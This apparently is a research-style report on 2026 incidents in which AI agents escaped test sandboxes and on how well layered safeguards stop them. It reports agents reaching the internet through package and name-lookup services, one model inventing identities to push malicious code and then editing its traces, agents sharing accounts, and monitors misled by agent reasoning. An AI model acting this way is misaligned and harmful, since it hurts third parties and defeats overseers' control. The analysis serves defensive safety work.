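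Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. That is plausible, since Claude used an available connection, but the incidents don't show whether it would have respected a closed boundary. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

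### AISI's tests with open internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also turned off the developers' classifiers. AISI did not tell the agents not to use the internet against real people or organizations, because it had not thought that safety-trained models clearly needed such an instruction.

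In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

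Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. This implies Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The virtual machines kept the agents apart inside AISI, but all the agents could write to the same public websites.

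The agents seem to have acted this way to solve the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led them to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope. Agents in other runs went outside that scope even though they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behavior. AISI can't tell when the agents recognized that they were dealing with real people.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its internal systems. This is only weak evidence that the sandbox was secure, because the agents already had internet access and so had little reason to test it. As in the attack on Claude Cowork, the trouble came through a connection that the operator had deliberately left open.

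AISI discovered the activity on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began to review the agent's work within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The activity had gone undetected since July 25 because nothing was monitoring the tests themselves as they ran. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted open internet access for weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

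### What the three organizations changed

OpenAI's first measures, on July 20, included blocking all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. It also blocked the agents' access to the package service and later removed the service from the environment. Under its longer-term plan, agents doing high-risk work may not reach the internet even indirectly, though they may use a controlled cache of online material for specific tasks. Separate controls around the sandbox and the wider computing cluster enforce these limits, so an agent would have to get past both.

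Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Security tests now run without internet access by default. The environment can contact only the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service are kept outside the environment. Testers are supposed to verify this setup before every evaluation, a check that would probably have exposed Irregular's mistake.

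AISI will now require a specific justification for internet access and is adding the detailed network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. A list of approved sites might not have been enough here, because the agents misused GitHub, which hosts many of the tools a security test might need. The controls would also have to block uploads and new accounts there.

OpenAI now requires research agents to run in microVMs, and Anthropic has moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation. These changes address the container escapes of July 9 and July 19, but they would not have closed the route through the package service. Stronger virtual machines also would not have affected Anthropic's or AISI's incidents, which involved no breakout.

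Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape before a series of tests begins. The attempt would take place offline and under close human supervision, and the model would be told to stop and report if it succeeds. OpenAI is building similar automated tests with its own models. Such tests are useful because environments change often, and a check made months earlier may no longer apply.

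Other changes reduce an agent's reasons to look for a way out. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, and AISI is adding the same check. Anthropic also recommends stating limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claiming that there is no access. If that claim is false, an agent that finds real systems may conclude that they are simulated. An instruction still applies if the boundary fails, although the agent may disobey it.

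All three organizations are adding monitoring that runs during tests. OpenAI's monitors read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and the most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI also continued testing after alerts in June and early July, so the duty to pause may matter more than the extra warning.

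Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that review transcripts afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught such behavior. OpenAI found that the safeguards in its products would also have made such attacks much rarer, but tests of a model's full abilities deliberately leave out many of these safeguards.

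Reviews of other tests have been more reassuring. In evaluations that used its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems. Models had exploited configuration mistakes but compromised nothing outside the sandbox. In an initial scan, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its evaluations. Such scans can miss cases, as Anthropic's first one did.

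### Incidents after the repairs

OpenAI announced new security measures on August 18. On September 20, an agent that was not supposed to have internet access got online again while working on an information-search task. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent sent questions to a public chatbot through the service that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions and stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months. It said it would not resume until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

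This failure was more like the one in July than like an escape from a virtual machine. OpenAI had removed the package service, but the sandbox still depended on another service that could pass messages out of it. An operator who blocks outbound traffic therefore has to check whether each supporting service could carry data out, including those that seem too basic to do so.

OpenAI responded faster this time. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, whereas the July agents had been back online for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. The known consequences were also much smaller. But there may have been another case that weekend. Transluce, an independent research group, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange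 on September 19 and 20. Kahn had received no answer from OpenAI about this.

The July attack on Hugging Face was an extreme case of a wider problem. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before July 20. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described another internal OpenAI model that tried to reach the internet. After the proxy it was meant to use stopped working, the model wrote its own networking code and probed nearby cloud services for another route. The agents in May had also started looking for alternatives when they could not get the files they needed. A broken connection or a missing file can lead an agent to start testing the boundary, even though it may look like a routine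 fault to the people running the test.

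## How much each layer adds and what it costs

A rough way to compare safeguards is to multiply the chance that an agent does something harmful by the damage it would cause. Adding this up over everything that might go wrong gives the expected harm of a task:

expected harm = *p₁d₁* + *p₂d₂* + …

Training, permissions and reviewers mainly lower the chance that an agent causes harm, *p*, while containment mainly caps the damage if it does, *d*. Some permissions also cap damage, such as a $38 limit on refunds.

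Suppose a coding agent sometimes spoils a file and, very rarely, deletes the company's production database:

| Failure | Chance per task | Damage | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled file | 1 in 100 | $50 | $0.50 |
| Deleted database | 1 in 100,000 | $2,000,000 | $20.00 |

Deleting the database is 1,000 times rarer than spoiling a file but accounts for 40 times as much expected harm. A reviewer that catches 83% of both failures reduces the total expected harm from $20.50 to about $3.50. Blocking the agent's access to the database reduces it to $0.50, although the agent still spoils as many files as before. If the agent needs the database for its work, the company can't block access and has to rely on reviewers and backups.

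These figures are invented. A real company would struggle to estimate the most important one, the deletion rate, but it could cap the damage without that estimate. Even after 10,000 tasks without a deletion, it could not rule out a rate of about 1 in 3,300, at which the expected harm would be $600 per task.

### Separation of duties, one stage at a time

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measures how much protection remains as a system gains layers. The design follows an old accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive action. It puts four roles between the agent and the operating system. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate, which is ordinary code with 17 rules, allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor checks the approval again before running the action, and an auditor later reviews the records.

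The test set has 313 cases:

- 54 ordinary tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 dangerous operations in disguise, worded so that simple rules miss them
- 31 attempts to misuse an approval
- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file

Jing fixed the cases in advance and ran them on eight versions of the system. The main results cover the 117 disguised operations that could actually run:

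| Version | Attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| All four roles | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Four roles, plus a check that the approved file hasn't changed | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

Only the last two steps, the file check and then the sandbox, each add a single mechanism. The file check didn't help against disguised commands, but it raised the share of approval attacks that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The sandbox then stopped 27 of the 36 disguised attacks that everything else had missed. The text gate stopped 64 disguised attacks, but it came first, when the easy ones had not yet been stopped.

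Jing told three models to seek approval before any dangerous action and gave them no other safeguard. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised operations, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash let through 56, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. This scoring is harsh because Jing counts a request for approval as if the action had run, assuming that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. The figures are therefore a poor guide to products in which a person answers the requests.

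All six failures among the ordinary tasks came from the sandbox. For example, the gate permitted work in the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder. Matching their permissions might recover some of the lost tasks. Jing first counted 11 failures, but five were harmless reads that the analysis had mistaken for writes. With 54 tasks, the true failure rate could be between about 5% and 22%.

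The 7.7% is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks on a copy of the real system, and five of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. The two rates are close only by coincidence, because the model had also predicted five successes among the 94, but none of those attacks was among the five that took effect.

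Three of the real successes deleted files inside the working folder, where the sandbox permits deletion, and the agent's own temporary files made a fourth unclear. The fifth escaped the sandbox and deleted a decoy file on another drive, and the sandbox gave no sign of it. The model treated a block on writing as a block on deleting too. The sandbox still clearly had an effect. Jing ran 88 attacks with the sandbox and its approval step on, then with both off, and 45 ran only with both off.

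The tests also exposed four defects that no design review had found:

- An approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so a file altered after approval could still run.
- An agent could use the same approval more than once.
- A programming error made two types of request fail every time, which looked like strictness.
- The audit record lost entries when several processes wrote to it at once, from 9.7% with two processes to 31.3% with eight.

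Jing fixed all four. The overall scores had hidden two of them, the faulty requests and the reusable approvals.

One person wrote the attacks and the defenses and tested them on one Windows computer. Testing a fixed list of attacks measures what share of them gets through, not the chance of stopping an agent that adapts. Such an agent can try something else after each refusal, and it needs only one of the nine remaining attacks. The escape to another drive was 1 result in 66, but an agent that knew about it could use it every time. If agents share what they find, as OpenAI's did, hundreds of them could use one discovery.

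### Checks on tool calls and on system calls

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) compares controls at different depths on 340 attacks, each combined with an ordinary bug-fixing task. In one attack, a tool checks a proposed code change, as advertised, but also secretly deletes a system file. A rule about tool calls can check only the request, which is harmless. The paper's system, also called AgentBouncer, pauses the system calls that the tool makes and blocks the deletion. Fixed rules and saved decisions settle almost all of these calls, and a language model judges about 8 of 28,000 per task.

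| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when not under attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| Fixed rules on tool calls (AgentSpec) | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Rules and a model on system calls (AgentBouncer) | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| Fixed rules on system calls, without the model | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

AgentSpec's score overstates how well it works, because its rules were close to the test's own attack patterns and much of its success came from one rule that refused any use of Python. Even so, it missed 89% of the attacks that used a malicious tool. The strictest control, in the last row, stopped every attack but also kept the agent from writing to the project it was supposed to repair. An ordinary sandbox allows those writes, so the 8.2% reflects a boundary that wasn't fitted to the task and isn't a fair estimate of how sandboxing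 affects an agent's ability to do its work.

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and a third of a cent in model fees to tasks that otherwise took about a minute. A rival system that watched for harmful events and then killed the process acted only after 24 attacks had taken full effect.

Permissions alone can work well when the attack is visible in the tool call. *ToolFence* (2026) checks the arguments of each call against the user's request. On ASB, one of the sets of simulated attacks used to test Progent, it cut attack success from 45.4% to 5.1% and took 1.8 times as long. A model that judged every call separately let through 7.0% of attacks. But ASB and the attacks in Joos and Pradel's study are too different to use these numbers to rank permissions against containment.

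The expected-harm model can put a dollar cost on blocked work. If a sandbox stops 11.1% of tasks and each stoppage costs $30 of developer time, the sandbox costs an average of $3.33 per task. That is worth paying to remove the $20 database risk, but not the $0.50 file risk. The same reasoning applies to CaMeL, which reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on one benchmark.

### What a hundredfold reduction leaves in place

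One of the largest measured reductions came from changing the harness and system prompt, without any boundary. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could cut this rate more than 100-fold. In preliminary experiments, Codex's harness and system prompt could cut it to less than 1% of the rate with the lighter, generic prompts that OpenAI uses in research.

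Suppose the rate at which agents attempt a harmful action fell from 10% to 0.1%. In the expected-harm model, that divides *p* by 100 but doesn't change *d*. Among 30,000 agents, about 30 would still try, and each could reach the same package service and stored secrets. One success could be enough if the agent shared it.

An attack that rarely succeeds in one setting may succeed often in another. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) gave one model the same malicious skill, a package of instructions for agents, in three harnesses. The model refused every time in one harness, but the attack succeeded 90% and 95% of the time in the other two. The researchers picked this case for its large gap, so it isn't typical. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8% of first attempts worked when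 the model operated a graphical interface.

A network block doesn't depend on the system prompt, although it can have its own flaws. OpenAI advises organizations to assume that no single control is fully robust and to use several independent controls for each purpose.

### How misses add up

If a reviewer misses a share *m* of risky actions, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* risky actions gets through is

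1 − (1 − *m*)*ᵏ*.

Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the risky actions in Anthropic's test. If misses are independent, the chance that it would let through at least one of ten such actions is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or 84%. A reviewer that missed only 1% would let through at least one of ten about 10% of the time, and at least one of 100 about 63% of the time. Few sessions contain ten risky actions, but a company that runs thousands of sessions will soon exceed ten in total.

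Auto mode limits repeated attempts at risky actions by handing control to the user after three blocks in a row. An agent that attempted only risky actions would have a 43% chance of getting one past the classifier before reaching that limit.

Real misses are rarely independent. A reviewer might always miss one kind of action, which makes up 17% of risky actions, and catch all the rest. If each session contains ten risky actions of a single kind, all ten get through in 17% of sessions and none get through in the others. The average is still 1.7 misses per session, but the misses occur together, which is when they can do the most harm.

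Attacks on an older model show some of this clustering. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Some attacks apparently kept failing however often the attacker repeated them, which is reassuring only if the attacker can't switch to a different attack.

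### When layers fail together

The usual argument for several layers is that their miss rates multiply. Two layers that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that check the same input:

joint miss rate = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. If *ρ* is 0, the combined miss rate is *p₁p₂*. In the example, the two layers together miss 5.5% if *ρ* is 0.5 and 10% if *ρ* is 1, in which case the second layer adds nothing.

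*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested combinations of safeguards on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Two model judges that each missed 10.5% of these actions would together miss 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Combining one of those judges with a layer of fixed text rules that missed 13.4% on its own reduced the miss rate to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted for independent errors. By Yang's stricter count, any two judges were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and choosing them from different companies didn't help. Rules plus a judge were equivalent to about two independent layers.

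Making a layer more accurate may also add nothing to the system as a whole. The original rules caught some actions that groups of three judges had let through. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer missed a fifth fewer actions, but any three of the judges already caught everything the new rules found.

Yang does not claim to have shown that the rules and judges fail independently. On actions from another team's dataset, every layer missed most cases, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between failing together and failing independently. No attacker adapted to the safeguards, and one who did would look for actions that both the rules and the judges miss.

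A permission rule and a sandbox work less alike than two judges do, so they may fail together less often. In Jing's test, the sandbox stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the rules had missed. But one setting can defeat both. In Claude Code, for example, a saved allow rule can also let a command run outside the sandbox. At OpenAI, adding more containers of the same kind would not have helped, because they all shared one package service.

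Designers can try to remove shared causes of failure. Auto mode's classifier, for example, never receives the text that a separate check scans for injected instructions. Anthropic argues that an attack must therefore get past both, and that text that fools the check cannot directly fool the classifier. This is a good reason to expect some independence, but it doesn't measure how much. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a key unanswered question whether an agent's protection layers fail independently enough for layering to provide real assurance.

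Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards that keep chatbots from answering harmful requests. Multiplying the rates at which attacks got past each safeguard underestimated how many got past the full set, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of attacks from one automated attacker and 19% from another that worked differently. To measure how much protection its layers provide, a company therefore has to test them together, against more than one kind of attacker.
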